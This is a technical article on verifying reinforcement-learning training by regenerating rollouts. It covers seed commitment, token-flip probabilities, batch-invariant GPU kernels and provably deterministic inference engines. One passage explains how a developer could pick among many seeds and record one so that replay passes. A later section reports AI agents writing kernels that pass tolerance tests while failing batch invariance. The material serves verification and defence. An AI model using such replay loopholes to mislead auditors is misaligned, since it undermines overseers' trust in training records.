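SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* gives 42 as the default sampling seed. If all eight rollouts for a prompt used that seed, a fully deterministic engine would generate the same response eight times, so the training software has to give each rollout a different seed. SGLang applies a request's seed even when its deterministic kernels are switched off, but then only the sampling noise is repeatable and the logits can still vary.

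When a company sells access to a model, the customer can choose the seed, and *DiFR* recommends letting customers set one on every request. A reinforcement-learning run has no customer, because the developer's own training software sends the requests. If the developer also chooses the seeds, it can try many, keep the response it likes best, and record that response's seed as if it were the only one tried. The recorded rollout will pass any replay, since the model's weights and that seed do produce it.

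A developer that chooses its own seeds can influence which responses the model trains on. If one honestly sampled response in 500 has a property the developer wants to train into the model, it needs to try about 500 seeds to find one that produces such a response. Choosing freely among 1,024 seeds gives the developer ten bits of influence over each rollout. The extra attempts use computing power, which a verifier might notice by other means, but replay would not reveal them.

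The seeds therefore have to be fixed before sampling, in a way the developer cannot control. One option is to compute each seed as a hash of a random value R, the training step, the prompt's number and the rollout's number. R could come from the verifier or from a public source. A hash of the model's weights would work poorly in place of R, because the developer could alter one unimportant weight to get a new set of seeds, and repeat this until it liked the results. If the developer knows R from the start of the run, it should also commit to the order of the prompts beforehand. Otherwise it could look for prompts on which the known seeds give the responses it wants.

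The rule must also set the number of rollouts for each prompt, or the developer could still generate extra ones and leave some out. If the rule requires rollouts 1 to 8, any omitted rollout will show up as a missing number.

Fixing the seeds leaves a developer very little freedom in choosing tokens. *DiFR* found that where the provider's and the verifier's tokens differed, there were typically only two or three plausible alternatives. Without a known seed, dozens of tokens may be acceptable at the same position.

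### The same noise with different logits

A seed fixes the noise but not the logits. Suppose that token A has a logit of 2.00 and token B a logit of 1.95, that T = 1, and that the seed gives them noise of 0.30 and 0.36. Their scores are 2.30 and 2.31, so the engine picks B. On the verifier's machine, a different order of addition raises A's logit by 0.02. With the same noise, A now scores 2.32, so the engine picks A. A little rounding can cause such a shift, since adjacent BF16 numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart.

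How often this happens depends on how close the choice is. With two tokens, A wins if

g_B − g_A < (ℓ_A − ℓ_B)/T.

The difference between two independent Gumbel numbers follows the logistic distribution, so the probability that it falls below x is F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A's probability p is therefore F((ℓ_A − ℓ_B)/T), the same as in the usual formula for converting logits to probabilities. If A's logit rises by a small amount δ, the threshold on the right rises by δ/T. The choice changes only if g_B − g_A lies between the old threshold and the new one. The slope of F at the threshold is p(1 − p), so

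probability of a flip ≈ p(1 − p)·δ/T.

In the example, p is about 0.51 and δ is 0.02, so the shift would change the choice in about one draw in 200. If A had a probability of 0.999, the same shift would change about one draw in 50,000. Most of the risk of a flip in a long response therefore comes from positions where no token has a probability close to 1. For a given p, a lower temperature makes flips more likely, because it gives the noise less weight relative to the logits. The approximation fails as T approaches 0. Greedy decoding has no noise, so a flip occurs if the shift is larger than the gap between the top two logits.

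The formula also works for a full vocabulary as long as only A's logit moves, because the highest score among the other tokens behaves like the score of a single rival. In reality many logits move at once. Daliri and colleagues give an exact result for that case. Let pᵢ be the developer's probability for token i and p′ᵢ the verifier's. If both use Gumbel-max with the same noise, they pick the same token with probability

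Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, p′ᵢ/p′ⱼ),

where j runs over the tokens to which both give some probability. This is at least (1 − D)/(1 + D), where D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. A mismatch therefore has a probability of at most about 2D. No sampling method can get it below D, even if the two sides exchange their probabilities first, so a better method could at best halve the number of flips.

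Inverse-transform sampling can change the selected token much more often than Gumbel-max. Suppose ten tokens each have probability 0.1, and rounding moves 0.001 of probability from the last token to the first. This shifts all nine boundaries between tokens by 0.001. The selected token changes if the random number u falls between a boundary's old and new positions, which happens 0.9% of the time. With Gumbel-max, the formula above gives 0.18%.

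The top-p filter can add to the difference between the two sampling methods. If rounding pushes a token just outside the filter, Gumbel-max picks a different token only if the removed one would have won. Inverse-transform sampling spreads the lost probability over the remaining tokens, which moves the boundaries between them again. Gumbel-max is therefore the better choice for a verifier that must tolerate small differences in the logits.

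### How small chances add up

Regeneration succeeds only if no token flips anywhere in the response. If each token has the same chance q of flipping, independently of the others, a rollout of n tokens comes out unchanged with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

For a whole batch of 1,024 rollouts the exponent is 1,024·n.

| Chance of a flip per token (q) | One rollout of 1,000 tokens unchanged | One rollout of 10,000 tokens unchanged | All 1,024 rollouts of 1,000 tokens unchanged |
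|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 2 in a billion | practically never | practically never |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 37% | practically never |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 90% | 0.004% |

*DiFR* measured over 98% token agreement between provider and verifier with shared seeds, which corresponds to a q of roughly 0.02. That is close agreement for re-scoring, but far too many mismatches for regeneration. Lowering q helps with single rollouts much more than with batches. For a 99% chance of reproducing all 1,024 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each exactly, q would have to be about one in a billion. At that point, eliminating the differences makes more sense than continuing to reduce them.

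The independence assumption is not realistic. Close choices are common in some responses and rare in others, such as those that mostly copy text from the prompt. If q varies between rollouts, more of them survive than the formula predicts from the average q, because those with a low q almost always survive. Rounding differences can also have a common cause, such as a change in batch size that affects every request in the batch. The table is a guide to orders of magnitude, and a verifier who needs the actual failure rate has to measure it.

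After a flip, the two texts rarely converge again. Every later token depends on the changed one, so the logits now differ by far more than rounding error. Even if both texts go on to make the same point, one may use an extra word, which shifts its later words by one position. If the noise depends on position, those words are then sampled with different noise.

### Divergence in practice

Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab prompted Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, 1,000 times for information about the physicist Richard Feynman. They used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, and still got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's place of birth, 992 continued with "Queens" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same.

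The 992 texts that agreed at token 103 must have diverged later, since the runs produced 80 different texts in all. However, each distinct text appeared 12 or 13 times on average, which would be very unlikely if every run had picked up its own independent errors over hundreds of tokens. The server probably used a limited number of batch sizes, each of which produced a repeatable pattern of rounding.

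The experiment used a single prompt and fairly short responses. Reasoning models have more opportunities to diverge because they write long chains of thought before they answer. Yuan and colleagues measured how much accuracy and response length varied across their twelve combinations of hardware and batch size, with greedy decoding in BF16. They compared two reasoning models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens, with two non-reasoning models, which were limited to 2,048.

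Across the twelve set-ups, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The standard deviation of its response length for a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model of the same size, the figures were 1.7 points and 211 tokens. In FP32, each model's response to a given problem was the same length in every set-up.

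The 9-point difference amounts to only about three problems, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by only 1 point, while the length of its responses still varied by almost 2,800 tokens. Individual responses change a great deal, but many of the changes cancel out in the average. Yuan and colleagues found the same with random sampling. The model's average accuracy in BF16 varied between set-ups by 1.7 points when it had 16 attempts at each competition problem, and by 0.4 points when it had 64. A verifier who compared only average rewards would therefore hardly notice differences that make token-by-token comparison impossible.

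They also show one of the flips. In one response, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and wrote "know". In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and wrote "have". These figures imply that the gap between the two logits shrank from about 0.125 to almost zero. The other tokens listed gained probability in the same proportion as "have", which suggests that only the logit for "know" had moved. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so the flip may well have come from a single rounding step in that logit. With random sampling at temperature 1, a shift of that size would change about 3% of draws at this position.

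In training, a changed token in one rollout can also affect other rollouts. If the changed response ends 2,000 tokens earlier, the batch size may change sooner for every rollout still in progress, which may change tokens in some of them. The changed response may also receive a different reward, which alters the weights that generate the next step's rollouts. A verifier checking a later step should therefore start from the developer's recorded weights for that step, as in proof-of-learning, rather than from weights regenerated by replaying earlier steps.

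### Tools, clocks and file paths

In an episode with tools, a changed token can alter a tool call. Suppose the agent searched a code repository for "parse_date" in the original run but searches for "parse_time" in the replay. The search returns different files, the agent edits a different function, and the final tests may give a different reward. The verifier can't use the recorded tool results from that search onward, because the record has no result for a search that the original run never made.

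An episode can also diverge while the model's tokens still match, if the environment returns different text. *Exact-Input Optimizer-Batch Replay*, in the documentation for the reinforcement-learning tool retrain, gives a timestamp, a generated file path and a database message as examples. Each becomes part of the model's next prompt and can change everything the model writes afterwards. A test program that reports "12 passed in 0.43s" on the developer's machine may report 0.45s on the verifier's. This change in input may shift the logits by much more than rounding would, and even a perfectly deterministic engine would not remove the difference.

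Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, had to address environment nondeterminism because their training method depends on repeatable environments. They train an agent to fix bugs in real software projects. They restore the repository to its state at selected points in an episode, have the agent try a different action from there, and compare the final rewards. If the environment behaves unpredictably, the comparison may credit an action with a difference it did not cause.

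Li and colleagues found several sources of unpredictable behaviour. Some tests depend on the time, the order in which they run or a random seed. Others need the internet, where package indexes and outside services change. Threads and file operations can also finish in a different order from one run to the next. To screen out affected tasks, they ran each task's known correct solution three times in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and shuffled tests, and kept the task only if every test gave the same result each time. This removed 6.8% of the candidate tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another. In the first collection, most of the rejected tasks had tests that depended on the order of items in an unordered set, randomized hashes or time zones.

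Three runs catch only the worst cases. A task whose tests fail at random one time in twenty has about an 86% chance of giving three matching results. The screening also checks only whether the correct solution passes the tests. It does not check whether the agent would see exactly the same text mid-episode, which a verifier needs for regeneration.

To make internet access repeatable, Li and colleagues froze a copy of the package index, so an installation command always fetches the same files. They also recorded the web requests that the tests made, and the replies, while running the correct solution. During training, a request gets the recorded reply if its method, address and content match. If nothing matches, they exclude the task. Some variation remained, for example in tests that depend on the order in which the file system lists files.

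A verifier whose machines differ from the developer's could also get different results from the same commands. Shell commands in these episodes time out after 60 seconds by default, so a command that takes 55 seconds on the developer's computer may time out on a slower one, and the agent would then read an error message instead of the result. An episode can include up to 50 actions. If each had even a 1% chance of returning something different, only about 60% of 50-action episodes would replay with every result unchanged.

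Repeating only the weight update avoids the environment altogether. retrain allows this by saving the exact batch used in the update, including the tokens, their old probabilities and the advantages. In its first test on a GPU, the repeated update had identical inputs and produced the same loss, but the final weights differed by about 8% of the size of the update.

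## Kernels whose results do not depend on the batch

Bao and colleagues give batch invariance a formal definition. Let x be one request's input, and let B and B′ be two batches that contain it, at positions i and i′. For a kernel K,

K(B)ᵢ = K(B′)ᵢ′

must hold in every bit, for every such pair of batches. The batches may differ in size, in the other requests they contain and in where x sits.

A batch-invariant kernel must round in the same way every time, so the order of its additions for one request must not depend on the other requests in the batch. Its results may still be no closer to the exact answer than an ordinary kernel's. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab released kernels that meet this condition for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations where it matters most.

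### Normalization

The usual normalization in current language models, RMSNorm, divides each of a token's d features by their typical size:

yᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε),

where the wᵢ are learned weights and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The only long sum is the one under the root. A batch-invariant kernel gives each token's row to a single processor, which computes the whole sum. On an H100, with its 132 processors, a batch of 132 rows gives each processor one row. A batch of 1,320 gives each processor ten, which it works through one after another. The order of addition within a row is the same in both cases.

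With only five rows, 127 processors have no row to process. An ordinary kernel might split each row across several processors, which would regroup the sum. The batch-invariant kernel leaves the extra processors idle. This wastes most of the chip, but only briefly, because five rows are very little work.

Gond and colleagues found that the Thinking Machines kernel was up to 50% slower than SGLang's standard kernel, and that SGLang's own batch-invariant kernel, written in Python, was up to seven times slower. They attributed the gap partly to fusion, which combines several steps into one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back. Fusion doesn't make a kernel depend on the batch, so batch-invariant kernels could probably use it to recover some of the lost speed.

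### Matrix multiplication

In matrix multiplication, each processor computes every sum in a tile of the output matrix from start to finish, without split-K. The tile size must also stay the same. Libraries normally use smaller tiles for smaller batches, which may use a different tensor-core instruction that adds the products in different groups. The Thinking Machines kernel therefore uses one tile size and one instruction for all shapes.

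This affects small batches most. Suppose a layer has 4,096 outputs per token and the tiles measure 128 by 128. Any batch of up to 128 tokens then produces 32 tiles, which leaves 100 of an H100's 132 processors idle. If the batch holds a single token, 127 of the 128 rows in each tile are also padding. Splitting every sum into four would create 128 pieces of work and use nearly all the processors, but a kernel that did this only for small batches would no longer be batch-invariant.

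Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab reported a speed loss of about 20% compared with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own library. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss on one of the multiplications in Llama 3.1 8B, where cuBLAS reached 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel reached 194. They attribute this to the missing split-K and the kernel's failure to use newer features of the chip. A chip reaches peak speed on large batches, which have enough tiles to occupy the whole chip without split-K, so the unused features probably explain most of that gap.

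*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded the matrix multiplications that two models performed while serving requests on H100s, then timed them with cuBLAS and with DeepGEMM, a DeepSeek library that the paper uses as a batch-invariant replacement. DeepGEMM took 0.99 times as long as cuBLAS for one model and 1.02 times as long for the other, with individual workloads ranging from 0.93 to 1.15. For BF16 matrix multiplication on this chip, batch invariance now adds almost no time on average.

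### Attention

Attention needs two precautions, one for the way the engine stores a request's context and one for the way the kernel splits it.

Suppose a kernel reads the context in blocks of 64 tokens, and 100 tokens of a request are already in the key-value cache when 50 more arrive. If the kernel handles stored and new tokens separately, it forms blocks of 64, 36 and 50. If all 150 tokens had arrived together, the blocks would have been 64, 64 and 22. The last token attends to the same 150 tokens either way, but the kernel adds their contributions in different groups. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before attention starts fixes this, because the kernel then reads one continuous sequence, with boundaries at 64 and 128 however the tokens arrived. Exact re-scoring requires prefill and decode to agree, and they can only agree if they share such a layout.

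The other precaution concerns decode, where an ordinary kernel splits each context evenly into enough pieces to fill the chip. A context of 1,000 stored tokens might be split into four pieces of 250. In a larger batch, two pieces of 500 may be enough, which changes the rounding.

Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab fix the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, a context of 1,000 tokens always gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The batch may affect which processor handles each piece and when, but not the boundaries between pieces. The kernel then combines the partial results in a fixed order.

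Always using four pieces would also make decode independent of the batch, but it would needlessly split a 200-token context and leave most of the chip idle when a single request has a context of 100,000 tokens. Boundaries at multiples of 256 are the same for every token, whereas the boundaries between four equal pieces would move as the text grew, from 250, 500 and 750 at 1,000 tokens to 300, 600 and 900 at 1,200. A verifier who re-scores a 1,200-token rollout processes all the tokens together, and would need a different set of boundaries for each one to match the engine's decode.

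Another option is not to split at all. Gond and colleagues list FlashAttention-3 as batch-invariant when its splitting is off, and SGLang's deterministic mode runs it this way. This becomes slow when only a few long requests remain. In a model that stores eight sets of keys and values per layer, one unsplit request gives the chip eight units of work for its 132 processors. If the request has 64,000 stored tokens, splitting them into pieces of 256 gives the chip 2,000 units. Xin and colleagues point out that steps in reinforcement learning with agents often end with a handful of very long rollouts still running.

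A rebuilt version of FlashAttention-3 splits at fixed intervals. It adds 3 microseconds to each call, and with the best interval, its splitting is within 6% of the speed of ordinary splitting. The width of the blocks that the kernel processes inside each piece also had to stay constant. In one model, changing that width altered 31 of 32 token log-probabilities.

Batch-invariant kernels slowed every operation that Zhao and colleagues timed. Matrix multiplication and attention accounted for most of the added time. Four groups of matrix multiplications each added 9 to 19 milliseconds, and attention added 14.

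### DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* explains how DeepSeek made all its kernels batch-invariant so that its models would compute the same bits in pre-training, later training and inference.

For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS throughout with DeepGEMM and stopped using split-K in most cases. It reports that, with other optimizations, its kernels match or beat ordinary split-K in most major scenarios. One multiplication with only 24 outputs per token still needs splitting, because it would otherwise use very few processors at small batch sizes. Its kernel writes each partial sum to a separate place in memory, and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order. This makes the result repeatable for a given batch. The result is also batch-invariant if the number of parts is the same at every batch size, but DeepSeek's report does not specify whether it is.

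DeepSeek did not want to split contexts in decode attention, but keeping them whole slows decoding when there are slightly more sequences than the chip can handle at once, a problem called wave quantization. If 140 sequences arrive at a chip with 132 processors and each processor takes one, the first 132 finish together, then the other eight run while 124 processors wait. The batch takes about twice as long as a batch of 132 would.

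DeepSeek's solution uses two kernels. The first assigns one processor to each sequence and handles all the full waves. The second handles the last, partly filled wave and assigns several processors to each sequence. These processors exchange data through fast on-chip memory. The batch determines which kernel processes a given request, so the scheme works only if both kernels produce the same bits. DeepSeek therefore designed the second kernel to add everything in the same order as the first. This can work because rounding depends on the order of the additions, not on which processor performs them.

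The report calls the overhead of its batch-invariant and deterministic kernels minimal, and that of batch-invariant decoding negligible, but gives no timings for either. The DeepGEMM measurements by Xin and colleagues support the claim for matrix multiplication but do not cover the two attention kernels, for which the evidence is DeepSeek's own statement.

Compilers can also affect rounding, for example by rearranging a formula or using a fast approximation of a function. DeepSeek writes many of its kernels in a language called TileLang, with such approximations off by default. It also made TileLang's compiler simplify formulas by the same rules as NVIDIA's compiler, so a TileLang kernel can match a hand-written one bit for bit. A verifier rewriting a developer's kernels independently would need similar control over the compiler.

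The backward pass needed different changes, because atomic additions can make its results vary even between identical runs. DeepSeek's attention kernel used to use atomic additions to combine contributions from many processors into the same totals. It now gives each processor its own buffer and sums the buffers in a fixed order. In the mixture-of-experts layers, several chips wrote to one buffer on a receiving chip, and the order of their data in the buffer depended on which arrived first. DeepSeek now works out the token order in advance and keeps data from different senders separate.

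*FoldAttention* (2026) instead makes the order of addition irrelevant in the backward pass of attention by rounding all the numbers to a common grid before adding them. Suppose a kernel has to add 1,024 numbers between −1 and 1, and first rounds each one to the nearest multiple of 2⁻¹⁴. Every partial sum is then a whole number of grid steps, at most 2²⁴ in magnitude, which FP32 can hold exactly. Since the additions need no rounding, every order gives the same total. The initial rounding changes each number by at most 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003. The kernel also needs a limit on the size of the numbers before it can choose the grid, and *FoldAttention* has a way to compute one with little computation.

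### Which kernel runs, and with what settings

An engine that contains only batch-invariant kernels can still give batch-dependent results, because the size of the batch can determine which kernel runs. Xin and colleagues therefore require both the kernels and the choice of kernel and settings to be batch-invariant. Engines commonly let this choice depend on the batch. For mixture-of-experts layers, they look up the settings in a table by the number of tokens in the batch. For all-reduce, they pick an algorithm by the amount of data to send.

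The choice of kernel settings sometimes has no effect on the results. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, all 18 tuned settings in the table gave the same bits as the single setting in SGLang's deterministic mode. The two block widths in attention gave different bits, and it is not possible to tell from the source code which choices will change the results. Testing every configuration is also impractical, because FlashAttention-3 has 18,472 of them for one number format and one common attention head size, and running each once would occupy four GPUs for nearly five days.

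Xin and colleagues' tool analyses the selection code instead. It traces each choice back to the quantities that depend on the batch, then finds the smallest set of intermediate values that, if held constant, would stop the batch from affecting any choice. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, nine constants were enough, three each for attention, all-reduce and the expert layers.

Neither measure helps if the calculation combines values from different requests. This can happen with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format with a narrow range. In one common scheme, the engine finds the largest value in a layer's whole input table and scales all the numbers to fit that range. An unusually large value in one request then changes the scale, and with it the rounding, for every other request in the batch. The text of neighbouring requests would therefore affect the result, which it did not do in Cankaya's experiments.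 Xin and colleagues recommend a separate scale for each token, or a scale fixed in advance.

Batch-invariant kernels now exist for chips from several manufacturers. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, several AMD Instinct models and Intel's accelerators. Results can still differ between platforms.

### Adding across chips

With tensor parallelism, the all-reduce that sums the chips' partial results must also add them in a fixed order. Gond and colleagues find that the ring version is not batch-invariant, but that the tree version in NVIDIA's communication library is batch-invariant with the right settings. Xin and colleagues wrote kernels that add the chips' results in the same order every time. On average, these kernels took 10% longer than the standard all-reduce for one model and 16% longer for the other.

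This is enough if the number of chips never changes. To get the same bits on two chips as on eight, the additions inside each chip and those between chips have to form a single scheme. Zhang and colleagues achieve this with what they call tree-based invariant kernels. Suppose a sum consists of eight partial products, k₁ to k₈. One chip would normally add them from left to right, while two chips would compute

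(k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + k₄) + (k₅ + k₆ + k₇ + k₈),

which groups them differently. The tree-based kernels always compute

((k₁ + k₂) + (k₃ + k₄)) + ((k₅ + k₆) + (k₇ + k₈)).

A single chip can evaluate the whole expression. Two chips can take one half each and add the results, and four can take one pair each. The same seven additions take place in every case, with the same inputs, so the rounding is the same. Zhang and colleagues prove by induction that this works for any power-of-two number of chips that share the products evenly. If T is the tree-shaped sum and L₁ to L_C are the groups of products on the C chips, then

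T(k₁, …, k_N) = T(T(L₁), …, T(L_C)).

The kernel works through the products in order and keeps at most one unfinished subtotal at each level of the tree, so it doesn't need to hold all the products at once. When a second subtotal reaches a level, the kernel adds the two and passes the result up, like carrying a digit in binary addition. If the number of products isn't a power of two, the kernel first adds them in small groups. For instance, 24 products become eight groups of three, which up to eight chips can share.

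Only layers that split their sums across chips need the tree, so the others use ordinary batch-invariant kernels. Zhang and colleagues also had to write their own all-reduce, because the tree all-reduce in NVIDIA's library uses a tree only between machines. Within each machine, where tensor parallelism usually runs, it adds results in a chain.

They tested the kernels on four models, using combinations of batch size (8, 16 or 32) and number of chips (1, 2, 4 or 8). The same combinations had produced seven or eight different outputs per problem with batch-invariant kernels alone. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did not fit on one chip, so they ran it only on two or more. With the tree-based kernels, each prompt produced the same output under all combinations. The token probabilities were also identical, whereas with ordinary kernels the largest gap between combinations averaged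 0.7 to 3 percentage points. These results held on two types of GPU, each tested separately.

The tests also exposed a problem outside the kernels. vLLM splits long prompts into chunks, and the version used in the tests had no option to turn this off. When memory was short, even repeated runs with the same settings could differ. For the largest model on two chips of one type, the tests had to process one request at a time.

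In BF16, the matrix multiplication kernel reaches only 63% of cuBLAS's speed for large batches, about 120 trillion operations per second against 190, because it has to store and add the extra subtotals. It does worse for small batches. In FP32 the two are about equally fast. Generating text with an 8-billion-parameter model on four chips took 22% to 63% longer than with ordinary kernels. Ordinary batch invariance accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of this, and the tree for another 5 to 30. Zhang and colleagues built the kernels mainly to show that the method works, and expect standard optimizations to make them faster.

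With these kernels, a verifier does not need to use the same number of chips as the developer. If the developer generated its rollouts on eight chips, the verifier could regenerate them on two of the same type, as long as the language model fits in their memory.

### Kernels that AI agents optimize

Among 83 published kernels, Bao and colleagues found 19 whose results depend on the batch. These included at least half of the attention kernels and a smaller share of those for linear attention, a variant that needs less compute. The other types had no confirmed cases, though several contained code that could cause batch dependence.

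The usual benchmarks miss these failures because they check only that each result is within a tolerance of a reference value. If the reference is 1.000 and the tolerance is 0.01, a kernel passes even if it returns 1.003 for a request on its own and 0.998 for the same request in a batch of 32. Passing such a test therefore does not establish batch invariance, however many shapes the test covers.

Bao and colleagues measured how often optimization produces such kernels by having three agent systems, all running Gemini 3.7 Flash, write fast kernels for 39 tasks on an H100. About 95% of the final kernels passed the ordinary correctness test, but only 67.6% of those were batch-invariant.

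They then repeated the experiment with two more checks. One reads the source code and rejects a kernel if the batch size can influence certain settings, such as the number of pieces in a split. The other runs a request alone and then in larger batches, and compares the results bit for bit. Rejected kernels go back to the agent with an explanation.

| Agent system | Batch-invariant without the checks | Batch-invariant with the checks | Speedup kept |
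|---|---|---|---|
| K-Search | 75.7% | 97.4% | 86.4% |
| Iterative Agent | 48.6% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| Evolve Agent | 78.4% | 89.2% | 102.0% |
| All three | 67.6% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

Some of the original speed came from depending on the batch. Tasks whose first kernel had failed kept 86% of their speedup, compared with 96% for the rest. But the Evolve Agent, which explores many designs in parallel, lost no speed overall, so a broader search can sometimes find a kernel that is both fast and batch-invariant.

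A developer that lets agents tune its inference engine during a long training run could lose batch invariance at any update, while its benchmarks showed only a faster engine. A verifier would then have to check the new kernels, and running them at a few batch sizes is a weak check. Bao and colleagues tried their two methods on 100 kernels known to fail. Running the kernels caught 55, reading the source code caught 83, and using both methods caught 92. Together, the methods also wrongly rejected 2 of 100 kernels with no known failure.

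## Deterministic serving as a whole system, and its cost

Even with batch-invariant kernels, an inference engine can compute different logits for the same request, because what it passes to each kernel depends on its current load and free memory.

### How the engine varies its work

Suppose the engine runs short of memory when a rollout has reached 5,000 tokens. It may delete the rollout's stored keys and values to make room for other requests, then recompute them when the rollout resumes. Decode produced the original keys and values for the generated tokens, but prefill produces the new ones. If the two round differently, the rest of the rollout continues from slightly different numbers than it would have if the engine had had enough memory to keep the originals.

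Cutting long prompts into chunks causes a similar problem. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts, a limit of 8,192 tokens per pass, and an attention kernel that splits the context every 2,048 tokens. SGLang's normal scheduler fills the pass with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. This cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into a piece that the kernel should process whole, and the position of the cut depends on the first prompt's length. In deterministic mode, SGLang stops at token 2,048 of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next pass.

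If eight rollouts share a prompt, their arrival times can also affect whether the later ones reuse context that the first one computed and stored. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of this reuse by changing only the cache setting. The engine handles one request at a time with a fixed seed and greedy decoding, which rules out batching and random sampling as causes. The outputs can still diverge, and quantization makes the divergence worse. The paper also cites a report that accuracy fell from about 78% to 60% when the cache interacted with recomputation. A drop that large probably involves a software error as well as rounding.

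### A definition for the whole engine

Qin and colleagues define determinism by the engine's output, without mentioning batches or caches. They fix a configuration W, which includes the model's weights, the number formats and everything about the chip and software that can affect a value. For each token of a request r, the engine outputs a pair (ℓ, y), where ℓ is the complete set of logits and y is the token. The ordered list of these pairs is view(r), a history of the request that doesn't record how the engine scheduled it.

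The engine is deterministic if, for any two requests r₁ and r₂ that run under W with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state,

view(r₁) is a prefix of view(r₂), or view(r₂) is a prefix of view(r₁).

The prefix condition lets one run end before the other, but every token and every bit of every logit must match up to that point. One request may arrive at an idle engine and the other at an engine full of competing requests and stored text. A verifier faces roughly this situation when replaying one rollout from a busy training run.

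The definition does not require correct answers. An engine that always returned zeros for the logits and chose token 0 would satisfy it. The definition also permits different results on another chip model or software version, because W would be different.

### Where the deterministic modes fall short

vLLM has a batch-invariant mode and SGLang has a deterministic mode. Qin and colleagues put both through the four tests that they had applied to the default modes, using two attention kernels for each: FlashAttention-3 and a kernel written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations matched in all 784 comparisons. SGLang with the Triton kernel matched in every batch and chunk test, but at only 3 of 384 positions when prefill took the place of decode, and in 13 of the 14 tests of stored context.

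On Gemma 3 4B, every combination failed some comparisons in every test.

| What changed (Gemma 3 4B) | vLLM, FlashAttention-3 | vLLM, Triton | SGLang, FlashAttention-3 | SGLang, Triton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size and order | 193 of 296 matched | 242 of 296 | 206 of 296 | 256 of 296 |
| Size of prompt chunks | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
| Prefill in place of decode | 5 of 384 | 192 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 384 |
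| Reuse of stored context | 11 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Qin and colleagues traced some of the mismatches to Gemma's sliding windows, which limit attention in some layers to the most recent tokens. In both engines, FlashAttention-3 uses the longest context in the batch to determine whether it has to enforce the window. For example, if the window is 1,024 tokens and every context in the batch is shorter, the kernel can skip the masking. If a request with 3,000 tokens joins the batch, the kernel switches to the masked version for every request. That version can use different tiles, in which case the numerical results for the shorter requests change.

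vLLM's Triton kernel has a subtler problem. An attention kernel keeps track of the largest score so far, starting from minus infinity, and measures the other scores against it. When the kernel processes a block in which the mask hides every token, it can replace minus infinity with zero. If the real scores are all negative, it then measures them against zero instead of the largest score, which changes the rounding. Whether it visits such a block depends on how it groups the tokens. In SGLang, the Triton kernels for prefill and decode simply use different algorithms.

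The counts do not measure how often ordinary requests would be affected, because the prompts were random tokens with lengths chosen near the points where engines change their behaviour. Qin and colleagues also stress that a mismatch need not be a bug. SGLang's deterministic mode passed LMSYS's own tests, producing only one distinct output per prompt over 50 trials, compared with up to 18 in normal mode. Those tests compared outputs from Qwen3-8B, with the reuse of stored context switched off for two of the three attention kernels, but did not compare prefill with decode.

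A mode can therefore satisfy a developer who wants the same text twice, but not a verifier who re-scores recorded tokens in prefill and expects exact logits. According to *Same Request, Different Answer*, SGLang reports consistent output with and without stored context for two of its three attention kernels. Passing a test on one model is also weak evidence of passing it on another. In Qin and colleagues' tests of stored context, FlashAttention-3 in SGLang passed all 14 comparisons on Llama but only 10 on Gemma.

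### An engine with a proof

Qin and colleagues' engine, Vosti, can change which requests run together and where their data sit in memory, but not the sequence of floating-point operations behind any token. At startup, it selects one set of kernels and settings for the model and chip, then uses them for every batch without searching for faster settings while running.

Vosti stores keys and values in pages that each cover a fixed number of tokens, and it never changes shared pages. To find a reusable page, it looks up a hash, then checks the tokens, their position in the text and the preceding page, so a hash collision cannot lead to the wrong page. At each step, it decides which stored pages each request will reuse before it registers new ones, so no request can read a page that is still being filled.

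These rules ensure that every stored key and value equals what the engine would compute by processing the same text from the beginning with an empty cache. If this holds before a step, it still holds afterward. The logits for a request therefore depend only on W and on the request's text so far. Two requests with the same prompt get the same first logits and, if their sampler states also match, the same first token. Their texts still match, so the same reasoning applies to each later token.

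Verus, a proof checker, verifies this reasoning for the engine's code, assuming that the kernels behave correctly. A separate program analyses the kernels. For matrix multiplication, it proves that a row goes through the same operations in the same order whether it is processed alone or in a batch of any size. For attention, it also proves that a completely masked block leaves the kernel's running totals unchanged, which rules out the problem in vLLM's Triton kernel.

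The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and the proof about 65,000, but checking the proof takes only 53 seconds on a large server. A verifier could check it independently but would still have to establish that the developer ran this engine. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the Triton compiler and the GPU work correctly and that no infinite values occur in attention. In tests on seven Llama and Gemma models, all 5,488 comparisons matched bit for bit.

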